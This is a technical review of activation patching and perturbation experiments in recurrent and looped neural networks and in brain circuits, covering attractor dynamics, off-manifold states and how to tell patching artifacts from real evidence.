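Suppose a disc moves toward another of the same size at rest. If they collide without friction, the struck disc leaves along the line between their centers. The discs are 0.5 units wide, so a sideways error of 0.05 units in the moving disc's path turns this line by about 6 degrees. After the struck disc has traveled 2 units, it is about 0.2 units off course, four times the original error. A network that predicts collisions well has to reproduce this growth in its outputs, and probably in its hidden state too.

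Growth in the displacement after a patch therefore doesn't show that the patch has broken something. To help identify the cause, the patched run can be compared with the native counterfactual, in which the input is changed instead. If the displacement grows by a similar amount there, the growth is part of the network's ordinary computation. The patch is a likelier cause if only the patched run diverges.

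The replay experiment with 100,000 random states is the closest evidence among these studies on large displacements in trained networks. GRU units soon return to a limited range, so these displacements could not grow indefinitely. Many of the states ended up in stable loops with the wrong actions. A very large patch may therefore leave the network in a different stable condition, rather than being repaired or amplified for long.

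None of these studies patches a chaotic trained network, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a network enlarges small displacements at an exponential rate of 0.1 per step, or about 10.5%, and its states never differ by more than about 1. A displacement of 0.001 reaches that limit after about 69 steps and then stops growing. Over 1,000 steps, the Lyapunov indicator would be only about 0.007, because most of those steps come after the growth has ended. A long horizon makes a negative value convincing, but it can also greatly understate how fast a network amplifies a displacement.

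Such a network would also limit what a patch can show. If a patched state differs from the native counterfactual by 0.001, the two runs are about 0.15 apart after 50 steps and have little in common after 70. Even if the patch wrote the right content, it would fail a test at step 100.

### Looped language models

A looped, or depth-recurrent, language model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Its state changes with each pass while the text stays the same, much like a recurrent network with a constant input, so one can ask whether later passes undo a patch.

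Some designs should encourage repair. The model in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) starts its loop from random noise and receives the encoded text again at every pass. According to the paper, this pushes the loop toward a fixed point that depends on the text, and without the repeated input the state can drift away from the text over many passes. A model that reaches the same state from different random starts has in effect recovered from a large displacement.

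But this repair would work like the copying unit's. The starting noise contains nothing about the text, and the input supplies the content again at each pass. If a given text has only one fixed point, the loop would also erase a natural state patched in from another text. Returning to the original state after a patch would show that the model can recompute that state, not that it protects a memory.

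Not every looped model is designed to reach a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether to aim for one, and that some prefer a small, fixed number of passes. The paper also describes an indirect test on a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained at a single depth. When the passes had to share keys and values, the stored quantities that attention reads, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 50.6 to 21.2. Sharing should do little harm near a fixed point, where the state is almost the same on every pass, so the drop suggests that this model's states still differed considerably between passes.

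*Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) likewise reports that a standard looped model is sensitive to the number of passes and that the scale of its state changes markedly. The paper's alternative guides the state more evenly toward an endpoint, and its predictions are more stable under numerical perturbations and changes in the number of passes. Stable predictions are weaker evidence of repair than a state that itself returns, though, because a displacement can persist in directions that don't affect the output.

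A direct test would displace the state after an early pass and measure its distance from the undisturbed run at every later one. The final distance depends on how many passes remain. If each pass halves the displacement, a quarter is left after two passes but less than a thousandth after ten, so a model with four passes could look fragile and one with thirty-two robust, even if both correct errors at the same rate. The test would also need more than random displacements, because these can miss the few directions that a network amplifies, as in the puzzle-solving networks of Viakhirev and colleagues. A patch chosen for its effect is more likely than noise to point in one of those directions.

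## What have perturbations of brains shown?

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier in recurrent brain circuits. They can excite or silence neurons with light or electric current, but they can't write a chosen state into a brain or copy one from another trial, so their experiments mostly test which displacements a circuit corrects and which last.

### What an attractor should do with a push

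*Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) models grid cells, which are neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that fire whenever the animal reaches one of many regularly spaced places. The model is a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons. Each neuron is inhibited by a ring of neurons around it, so activity settles into a regular pattern of blobs. Sliding the whole pattern across the sheet gives another stable pattern, and together these patterns form the attractor manifold. Signals about the rat's speed and heading slide the pattern as the animal moves, so the pattern's position on the sheet tracks the rat's position in the room.

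If opposite edges of the sheet are connected, a pattern that is rotated, stretched or missing a blob lies off the manifold and quickly recovers. A rotation, for example, disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. Burak and Fiete therefore predicted that stimulating some of the neurons would cause no lasting change unless the stimulation had a component along the manifold. If that component was large, the whole pattern should shift to the nearest stable position, including the activity of unstimulated neurons. In rival models, each grid cell tracks the animal's position separately, so the stimulated neurons should stay shifted relative to the rest.

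"Nearest" is a simplification, because in the two-variable line attractor described earlier, a push at right angles to the line still changed the stored value by 1. The wiring also affects which pushes last. If the edges of the sheet aren't connected, the pattern is stable at any angle, so a push that rotates it should last. A weak push that slides it may not last, because the edges tend to hold the pattern in place.

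*Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a review by Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), explains that a push along the manifold shifts the activity pattern but preserves its overall structure, while a push off the manifold deforms it. The two kinds of push should therefore look different in recordings.

### Silencing one hemisphere or both

A circuit can also recover because another part of the brain restores it. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied mice that had to remember during a delay whether to lick left or right. Premotor cortex neurons in both hemispheres fire differently depending on the planned direction.

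When the researchers silenced one hemisphere with light, its planning activity disappeared. Once the silencing ended, the activity quickly returned to where it would have been without the interruption. The mice's choices hardly changed if the silencing ended at least 0.3 seconds before the signal to respond. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the difference in activity between left and right trials didn't come back.

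The silenced hemisphere therefore recovered its plan from the other one, much as two intact copies restored the third in the three-copy memory described earlier. When Li and colleagues cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain a plan by itself but could no longer recover one after being silenced.

Someone who recorded only from the silenced side would have seen the activity return and might have attributed this to an attractor in the local wiring. The catching up is some evidence against that explanation, because a process that had merely paused would still have been behind when it resumed. The failure after silencing both sides suggests that no other brain area held a copy of the plan that could restore it without the premotor cortex.

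According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, activity in this area after a perturbation either returns to the planned side or switches to the other. This suggests that the two choices have separate attractors with a basin boundary between them, unlike the continuous manifold in the grid-cell model.

### Three accounts of the motor cortex

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, perturbed the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. They wanted to decide between three accounts of how this area generates movement. All three are consistent with the low-dimensional activity seen during ordinary reaches, so recordings without perturbations can't distinguish them.

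On the first account, the motor cortex is a reservoir, a network that can produce patterns in many dimensions, of which a simple reach uses only a few. On the second, a small subspace determines how the activity develops, and the rest of the state has little influence. On the third, inputs from other brain areas keep the state on a fixed path. The accounts differ in what they predict after a push:

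| Account | Push outside the subspace used for the task | Push inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | Long, complex response | Long, complex response |
| Subspace-structured dynamics | Fades quickly | Lasts and follows the task's normal dynamics |
| Path-following | Fades quickly | Fades quickly |

The researchers first made excitatory neurons in two monkeys light-sensitive and stimulated them with light for 200 milliseconds at various points in the trial, from before the target appeared to the reach itself. Firing rates changed up to 2 millimeters from the light source. The population state moved further than the "task diameter", the largest distance between any two states on the average paths of unstimulated trials. But the displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off, and the reaches were unchanged, though the monkeys were slightly slower to start when the light hit the premotor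 cortex just as the go signal appeared.

The light moved the state by the same vector for every reach direction, so it left the differences between reaches intact. This would be equivalent to adding one fixed vector to an artificial network's hidden state in every run.

The rapid decay is evidence against a reservoir, in which almost any push should have had long-lasting effects. It was also puzzling, because much of the displacement lay in the directions along which activity varies most during reaching. Activity changes slowly in those directions, so one would expect a push along them to fade slowly too. A linear model of the dynamics, fitted to unstimulated trials, incorrectly predicted this slow decay.

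When O'Shea and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the stimulated trials as well, it reproduced the rapid decay. But when they shuffled the push across neurons, the model again predicted too slow a decay. It had apparently captured how this particular push fades, but not why such pushes fade in general.

### High variance is not the same as influence

Their explanation distinguishes two sets of directions. The *task activity space*, which PCA can find, contains the directions in which activity varies most during the task. The *task dynamics space* contains the directions that determine how task-related activity develops. The state's next position in this space depends only on its current position in it.

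These spaces can differ because cortical dynamics are non-normal, as three variables are enough to show. Let m be a stored value, E the activity of excitatory neurons and I that of inhibitory neurons, both measured from baseline:

m(t+1) = m(t)

E(t+1) = I(t+1) = 5(E(t) − I(t)) + 3m(t)

Without a perturbation, E and I both settle at 3m. If m ranges from −1 to 1, the states lie on a line of length 8.7 from (−1, −3, −3) to (1, 3, 3). E and I account for 95% of the variance along this line, but only m determines the network's long-run state.

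| Push | Displacement at once | After 1 step | After 2 steps | Lasting change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to E | 2 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 to m | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The push to E grows to 1.6 times the whole task range and then vanishes. At its peak, 97% of its length lies in the task activity space, so a researcher relying on PCA would expect it to matter. The push to m is smaller, but it lasts. In the terms used for the two-variable line attractor, the activity lies along the right eigenvector, (1, 3, 3), and the left eigenvector, (1, 0, 0), determines how much of a push lasts.

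O'Shea and colleagues built a much larger version, with 1,500 to 2,500 units. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, and excitation and inhibition balanced each other. The task dynamics space had one dimension for every hundred units. They fitted the network only to unstimulated trials, then gave random positive inputs to some of its excitatory units. As in the monkeys, the displacement was large, overlapped strongly with the task activity space and decayed rapidly.

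The network first turned the extra excitation into joint activity of excitatory and inhibitory units. At the next step, the excitatory and inhibitory activity largely canceled. The remainder overlapped with the task dynamics space only as much as expected by chance. A random push of length 1 in N dimensions overlaps with a K-dimensional subspace by about √(K/N) on average, here √(1/100) = 0.1. The joint activity also accounts for much of the variance during ordinary reaches, which explains why the displacement looked relevant to the task.

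A model can therefore fit ordinary activity well and still predict perturbed activity poorly. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports a similar result for two recurrent models fitted to recordings. One had spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, with inhibition acting only over short distances. The other matched unseen, unperturbed trials more closely but predicted the effects of light stimulation less accurately.

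### Electrical stimulation that altered the reach

Subspace-structured dynamics and path-following both predict that a push outside the relevant subspace will fade, so the light experiment couldn't distinguish them. Distinguishing them required a push inside the subspace. The researchers turned to electrical stimulation, which can evoke movements when applied to the motor cortex, because they reasoned that a stimulus that altered the movement had probably reached the task dynamics space.

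In two other monkeys, the researchers stimulated through an electrode, usually for 200 milliseconds, and recorded nearby neurons with a dense probe. In some sessions, mostly in primary motor cortex, stimulation during the reach visibly deflected the hand.

The current acted in part like the light, shifting the neural state in the same way for all reaches. In many sessions, it also pulled the states for different reach directions and stimulation times toward a common point. This contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped. It resembles a partial ablation that moves each run's state part of the way toward one fixed state. The researchers measured the contraction as the ratio of the variance with stimulation to the variance without, so a ratio of 0.64 means that distances between states shrank to 80% of normal.

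In primary motor cortex, sessions with more contraction also had larger changes in hand velocity. Contraction accounted for about 63% of the variation in these changes between sessions, while the length of the overall displacement didn't predict them. In premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and behavior was weaker and not statistically significant.

This correlation doesn't prove that the contraction caused the change in movement, because the current ranged from 20 to 160 microamperes across sessions, and a stronger current might both contract the states and directly activate the cortex's output fibers. But the time course of recovery provides separate evidence that the current had reached the task dynamics space. O'Shea and colleagues took the part of the displacement in the model's task dynamics space at the end of stimulation and ran the model forward from there for 200 milliseconds.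 Although they had fitted the model only to unstimulated trials, its predictions correlated strongly with the recorded recovery in most datasets. A version with scrambled dynamics but the same time constants predicted the recovery less well.

The long-lasting effects are evidence against path-following, in which every push should fade quickly. The successful predictions also mean that the dynamics fitted to ordinary reaches held for states far from the usual paths. So an off-manifold state can be informative about a circuit's normal dynamics if a model fitted without perturbations correctly predicts what follows. The circuit in this case may extend beyond the motor cortex, which is strongly connected in both directions with the thalamus. O'Shea and colleagues think the dynamics they measured probably reflect both regions.

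### Pushing along and across a line attractor

The experiment closest to Burak and Fiete's prediction used a different circuit. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, stimulated a small region of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. Activity there builds up during a fight and persists afterward, as though the circuit kept a running measure of aggressiveness. The same happens when a mouse only watches other mice fight. This made the experiment possible, because the mouse's head had to be fixed for imaging, which prevented it from fighting.

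The researchers fitted a statistical model of the dynamics to each mouse's neural activity, recorded while the mouse watched a fight. The model contained a slow direction along an approximate line attractor and a faster direction at right angles to it. After removing the other mice, they chose five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the directions and stimulated them with light aimed at individual cells. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

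| Neurons stimulated | During the pulse | In the 20 seconds after it | After repeated pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the slow direction (8 mice) | State moves along the line | Decays slowly, not back to the starting level | Activity builds up, then levels off after the third pulse |
| Five from the fast direction (7 mice) | State moves off the line | Returns close to where it was | No build-up |

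Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither direction didn't move the state along either one. In another test, Vinograd and colleagues moved the state along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to its new position on the line, not to the original baseline. A system with a single fixed point could also correct a push off the line, but it would be harder to explain why such a system returned to two different places.

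The line attractor leaks, with measured time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds in the slow direction, so 67 to 90% of a push should remain when the next pulse arrives. Successive pushes should therefore build up, like repeated edits to a slowly decaying Mamba state. The leak alone would slow this build-up but wouldn't stop it after three pulses. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line has an end, although the stimulated neurons or the imaging signal could also have reached a limit.

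The slow decay might have come from the stimulated cells themselves instead of the network, so the researchers left out those cells and all neurons within 50 micrometers of them. The remaining neurons in the slow direction still accumulated the pulses, as Burak and Fiete's prediction of a coordinated shift requires. When the researchers stimulated single neurons in the slow direction, they mostly affected other neurons in that direction. Mice with stronger connections of this kind also had slower-decaying attractors. The correlation was high (r² = 0.87) but came from only eight mice.

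The stimulation was on-manifold only in a limited sense. The stimulated neurons of the slow direction reached about the same activity as when the mouse watched a fight, and the state moved along the line in the fitted model. But five neurons firing together at regular intervals may still be an unusual combination in the full population. The experiment shows how the circuit retains a perturbation, but because the stimulation didn't visibly change the mouse's behavior, it doesn't show that the perturbed state makes a mouse more aggressive.

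### What carries over to artificial networks

In artificial networks, too, the directions of high variance can differ from the directions that drive the dynamics, because any non-normal update can separate them. The particular cause in the cortex doesn't apply to them, because a unit in a GRU or an LSTM can excite some units and inhibit others. Researchers therefore can't assume that these networks strongly amplify the same pattern of joint activity, and have to find the amplified directions separately for each network.

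The monkeys' robustness to light is also a poor guide to how a network will react to a patch chosen for its effect on the output, because the light didn't target the task dynamics space and was likely to miss it. The light was more like the random noise that researchers added to the maze agents' hidden states.

Stimulation could become more selective. *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control* uses simulations to study how many independently controlled light sources an experimenter would need to steer a neural population's activity along chosen directions, and how to divide a fixed number of channels between recording and stimulation. Neither problem arises in an artificial network, where an experimenter can read and write every unit.

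Displacement is also harder to measure in a brain. No trial repeats exactly, so there is no identical unperturbed run to subtract, and O'Shea and colleagues mostly compared averages over stimulated and unstimulated trials. In the light experiments, they also had to combine neurons recorded a few at a time. An average can hide lasting effects. If a push moved the state by +1 in half of the trials and by −1 in the other half, the average displacement would be zero even if the state never recovered. The monkeys' reaches were unchanged, which makes this less likely in their case, at least for directions that affect movement.

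Unrecorded neurons make it harder to tell where a recovery came from. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) describes the difficulty of inferring recurrent dynamics from recordings of only part of a circuit. Li and colleagues addressed this problem by silencing the suspected source of the recovery. The same approach works in artificial networks, where the experimenter can patch or clamp other units to find which ones restore a patched unit. The experimenter can also replay the inputs exactly, which isn't possible with the signals that reach the motor cortex from elsewhere in the brain.

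Brain experiments have an approximate counterpart to the native counterfactual, since neurons also fire without stimulation. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, made single neurons in the visual cortex of resting mice fire a few extra times, which briefly activated a large part of the surrounding network. Ten times as many extra spikes made the response only about 1.6 to 2 times as large. Spikes that occurred naturally followed a different scaling law, as Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) point out in a commentary, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*. It was also easier to tell from the surrounding activity which neuron had fired when the experimenters had caused the spike.

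The same kind of event can therefore have different effects depending on whether it was induced or arose naturally. Farrell and Toyoizumi propose classifying perturbations as "on-dynamics" or "off-dynamics" by whether they fit the paths that activity typically follows and its direction along them. Most of the induced spikes would be off-dynamics, but so would some natural spikes that occurred at unusual moments.

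## When is an effect an artifact, and when is it evidence?

A patched state can be far from any state the network visits and still lead to an ordinary result, because later computation may ignore the unusual part. In their paper on divergent representations, Grant and colleagues call such a divergence *harmless*. They call it *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change, whose effect appears only in contexts the experimenter didn't test.

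Harmlessness has an exact definition. Let ψ stand for everything the network computes after the patch. A displacement v lies in the *behavioral null-space* of ψ if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h)

for every natural state h under consideration. If the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, for instance, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ changes nothing. More displacements are harmless if only the sign of a variable matters. Copying a value of 0.5 into a run where the variable is normally near 3 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but both values are positive, so the output stays the same.

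Even these displacements are harmless only for claims about ψ as a whole. They change how much h₁ and h₂ each contribute to the sum, so a claim about either contribution could still be wrong.

### A class flipped by a silent unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network small enough to work by hand. The state has four numbers and feeds three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

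u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three outputs and answers "class A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. The mean-difference patch takes a B state and adds the average A state minus the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
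| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch turns both B states into class A. The first B state flips only because of the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural states. An experimenter who looked only at the predicted class would think the patch had revealed how the network recognizes class A. The second B state flips through the first unit, which a natural A state also uses. The paper's description of the patch as crossing the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit is therefore true only of the first B state.

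As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The flip disappears, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But both patched states move to the same point, the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A (last row). The check therefore also undoes the second flip, even though that flip used an ordinary unit.

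A patch can also give the right answer for the wrong reason without activating any normally silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The target state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the source produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1. Each value is within its natural range, but on natural inputs the output depends only on h₃ and h₄, which the patch didn't change. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

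An experimenter who searches for an effective direction is more likely to run into such cases. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. The first and third units both equal the input, the second is always 0, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. Patching along the sum of the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, raises both units by 2. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as for input 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch uses the difference in the first unit, which has no influence on the output, to change the second, which does have influence but normally never varies.

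Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes, showing that it was an illusion. In a recurrent network, this test has to measure a later output as well as the current one. For example, in the two-variable line attractor, y is disconnected from the current output but affects every later one.

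### How far ahead is a patch harmless?

With three output classes, the ReLU example also shows a dormant change. Grant and colleagues set the score for A to u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, the score for B to a constant 0.25, and the score for C to u₃ + v − 1, where v comes from the context. The network outputs the class with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter. For the first patched B state, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. When v = 0, the network outputs A, as the experimenter intended. It outputs C once v exceeds 0.75, but none of the four natural states produces C unless v exceeds 1.25. When v = 1, the patch therefore produces C, which is neither the source's answer nor the target's.

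In a recurrent network, the context includes every input still to come, and "later computation" includes every future timestep. A displacement that has no effect at step t may affect the output at step t + 5. For example, if six units each pass their value to the next unit at every step, and the output depends only on the sixth, a patch to the first unit doesn't change the output until the fifth step after the patch. A claim that a displacement is harmless must therefore specify a horizon H, the number of steps over which the outputs stay the same, and the set of inputs for which that holds.

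For a linear network with a fixed Jacobian J and output weights w, a displacement d is harmless over H steps if

w · Jᵏ d = 0 for k = 0, 1, ..., H

In the two-variable example, a patch to y meets this condition at k = 0 and fails it at k = 1. In a linear network with N units, checking the current output and the next N − 1 is enough, because if the patch changes none of them, it won't change any later output. In a nonlinear network, the patch may still change a later output, because a later input can open a gate that was closed throughout the test.

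Chen and Liu calculated how small changes in the hidden state affect the next eight predictions of their disc-collision networks. Each prediction consists of eight numbers, so the result is a matrix with 64 rows and 192 columns, one column for each number in the state. At least 128 independent directions in the state therefore have no first-order effect on these predictions. Twelve predictions contain 96 numbers, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 96 directions. If both matrices have full rank, 32 independent directions that have no first-order effect over eight steps do have one over twelve.

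Some dormant changes can affect behavior only for a limited time after the patch. Suppose the two-state memory x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) stores +0.96 and a patch lowers it to +0.05. The sign is the same, so without further input the memory climbs back to +0.96, but it reaches only 0.10 after one step and 0.20 after two. An input that subtracts 0.15 from the memory would flip it if it arrived immediately or one step later, but not after two steps. At +0.96, the same input has no lasting effect. An experimenter who tested the patch only with blank inputs would see the memory recover and conclude that the patch was harmless.

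### What is the patch supposed to show?

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, so no fixed list of harmless divergences can exist.

In the two-unit line attractor, for example, the sum of the two units is 1 everywhere on the line. A patch to (0.7, 0.7) sets the sum to 1.4, and the dynamics then return it to 1. This return is good evidence that the dynamics correct errors in the sum. It is weak evidence about what the network stores, because a sum that is 1 everywhere on the line can't distinguish one input from another. Testing the error correction requires an off-manifold patch, since states on the line have no error to correct.

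Someone making a claim about control, that a direction is sufficient to steer a network's behavior, may not care which pathway the effect takes. Liu and Chen, in their study of planted pathways, accept that computation outside the natural range may be fine for such a claim. The contexts tested still matter, because a dormant change could make the steering fail on an input the experimenter never tried. The stronger claim that the network uses this direction on ordinary inputs needs evidence that the patch works through the ordinary computation.

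A rule that ignores the claim being tested can mislabel both evidence and artifacts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, first checks whether a patched activation is unusual. It labels an unusual activation pernicious if the patch produces at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, and harmless if it produces less. In the ReLU example, this rule would label the second flip pernicious, although that flip used an ordinary unit. In the two-variable line attractor, it would label a very large patch to y harmless because the output doesn't change immediately, although the whole patch ends up in the stored value.

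The library's first check may also be too sensitive. It flags any state with a Mahalanobis distance above 2, meaning its distance from the mean in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. In 192 dimensions, a typical natural state has a distance of about 14 if the states follow a normal distribution. Unless the library rescales the distance, the check would flag almost every natural state.

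Whether an effect is an artifact or evidence depends on the claim being tested, so the researcher should state the claim before the experiment. Otherwise almost any response can count as evidence for something. For example, the researcher could conclude that the network corrects errors if the state returns after the patch, or that the patched direction stores information if it doesn't.

### Ordinary inputs also push the state off the manifold

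Ordinary words also push the state off the attractor manifold before it settles. If a patch resembles such a push, the state then changes as it regularly does during normal processing, so being off the attractor is no reason to dismiss the effect.

The sentiment networks support this objection. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the displacements caused by words such as "not", "never" and "extremely" and found that a plane accounted for 96.2% of their variance. Negating words lie in one part of the plane and intensifying words in another. On average, displacements shrink to about 37% of their size after 2.6 words along one axis and 4.3 words along the other.

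They also trained a GRU on an invented language in which "not" reverses the next four words and "extremely" doubles only the next one. "Not" displaced the state off the line for four steps and "extremely" for one, matching these rules. To test whether the displacement causes the change in meaning, they removed part of it. Deleting the component associated with a single fast-decaying mode of the linearized network completely removed the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and deleting the components for a pair of modes did the same for "not". These edits changed states that were off the attractor, but they still revealed how the network handles context.

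The resemblance has to include size as well as direction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximate a word's changed effect as a sum of terms, each proportional to the displacement along one direction, and three directions capture 98% of the variation. In the invented language, "bad" counts −1 by itself and +1 after "not", so the displacement from "not" adds 2. The formula predicts that a patch in the same direction but three times as long would add 6, making "bad" count +5, more than any single word in the language. Whether the network would do this is unknown, because the formula comes from displacements of natural size. Either way, the response would no longer show how the network processes "not bad".

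To measure how closely a patch resembles a natural push, a researcher can run the network twice from the same state, once with an ordinary word and once with a neutral one. The difference between the two resulting states is the natural push. Repeating this for many words and starting states gives a collection of directions and lengths to compare with the patch. The starting state matters because a push that is common at the beginning of a review may never occur after "not".

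*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2025) fits a recurrent network to recordings of 7,884 neurons in the motor cortex of mice that had to remember whether to lick left or right. In the main model, ten directions of activity drive the recurrent dynamics. Three encode the stimulus, the choice and the response. The other seven, called the residual directions, encode the task only weakly.

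Early in the memory period, pushes along the choice direction usually faded. Strong enough pushes along a few of the residual directions flipped the choice, although each of these directions accounted for only 1 to 4% of the variance. Pushing the 20 to 30 neurons most aligned with such a direction for 100 milliseconds also flipped the choice. When Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues examined trials in which the mice chose wrongly, they found that the activity had mainly shifted along residual directions. The mice's own errors therefore seem to involve similar shifts, which suggests that the flips are not just an artifact of pushing the activity where it hardly varies. The argument would be complete if the natural shifts were also about as large as the pushes that flipped the choice.

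Their control is less informative. Random pushes outside the ten directions left the choice unchanged, but the model's design largely guarantees this because activity outside those directions doesn't enter the recurrent connections.

Natural variation can sometimes replace the patch. *Neural Dynamics Underlying False Alarms in Extrastriate Cortex* treats each trial's departure from the average path as a perturbation and estimates how strongly the activity pulls back toward that path. In recordings, random measurement errors can look like this pull, because an error at one moment is usually gone at the next. An artificial network has no measurement error. A researcher can take two ordinary runs that reach slightly different states, give both the same inputs from then on, and see whether the states converge.

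### Testing two patches with the same final effect

The two-variable line attractor is linear, so it has no hidden pathway, but we can add one. Let a third unit, r = max(0, y − 1.5), feed into x:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5y(t) + 2r(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

A positive word adds 1 to y, a negative word subtracts 1, and at least one neutral word always separates any two such words, so y never exceeds 1.34. r is inactive on every review, and the output is still x.

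Suppose an experimenter wants to raise the final total by 1, as one positive word would. Starting from (0, 0), a patch of (0, 1) does this, and so does a patch of (−2, 2). The second works only because it activates r. These are the results of the usual tests:

| Test | Patch (0, 1) | Patch (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output at once and after 1, 2 and 3 steps | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | −2, 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
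| Lasting change in output | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the visited states | 0 throughout | At least 0.66, then 0 after one step |
| Random patches of equal length with a lasting change of 0.9 to 1.1 | 6% | 1% |
| Lasting change at half, full and double size | 0.5, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 6 |
| Highest activity of r | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lasting change with r switched off | 1 | 0 |
| Lasting change if y was −0.5, 0 or 0.5 before the patch | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
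| Distance from the native counterfactual at once and after 1 and 2 steps | 0, 0, 0 | 2.24, 0.71, 0.35 |

**Distance from visited states over time.** The second patch starts outside the visited states, but one step later the state is (0, 1), where a positive word would have put it, and the network runs normally from there. A return to visited states therefore doesn't validate a patch, because the hidden pathway may already have produced the effect. The later behavior does show how the network continues from a state it normally reaches. If the distance stays large instead, every later output comes from a state the network doesn't normally reach, and claims about ordinary processing need support from the other tests.

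If random patches of equal size often have the same effect, the experimenter has probably just disturbed the network. If they rarely do, the effect is specific to the chosen patch, but the patch may still produce it through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The second patch in the table does even better on this test than the first.

The random patches must move the state as far as the patch being tested, which is easy to get wrong with deletions. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the three main context directions from the state at every step, accuracy fell by roughly 4%, about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. But three random directions in a 200-dimensional space contain only about 1.5% of a state's squared length on average, so this control probably moved the state much less.

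In a sweep of patch size, an effect that grows in proportion to the patch, up to the size of natural pushes, suggests a single route. The first patch behaves this way until y reaches 1.5. The second has no lasting effect at half size and a large one at double size, which suggests a threshold. A threshold alone doesn't prove that the effect is an artifact, since a two-state memory also has one at its basin boundary. We also need to know whether natural pushes ever cross it.

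Real networks can respond unevenly without any planted unit. Chen and Liu measured how their networks' predictions respond to small pushes from the unpatched state, the patched state and the point halfway between. If the response changed steadily from the unpatched state to the patched one, the halfway response would be the average of the other two. The measured halfway response differed from that average by 8 to 52% of the total change, depending on the network and on whether the patch affected collisions. Some unevenness is to be expected in a network that has to predict collisions.

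**Activation audits.** An audit checks the patched timestep and every later one for units that become active only after the patch. GRU and LSTM units are rarely exactly zero, so the audit has to compare their values with their range on ordinary inputs. The output may not depend on an unusual value. Switching the unit off, as in the table, or restricting it to its natural range shows whether the effect depends on that value.

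Liu and Chen tested such restrictions in their transformers with planted pathways. They forced each later unit into the range seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the pathways pushed individual units out of range, the method separated false successes from genuine ones with average scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the cancellation example, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with nearby natural patterns helped in most cases, but did no better than guessing on one task with one model.

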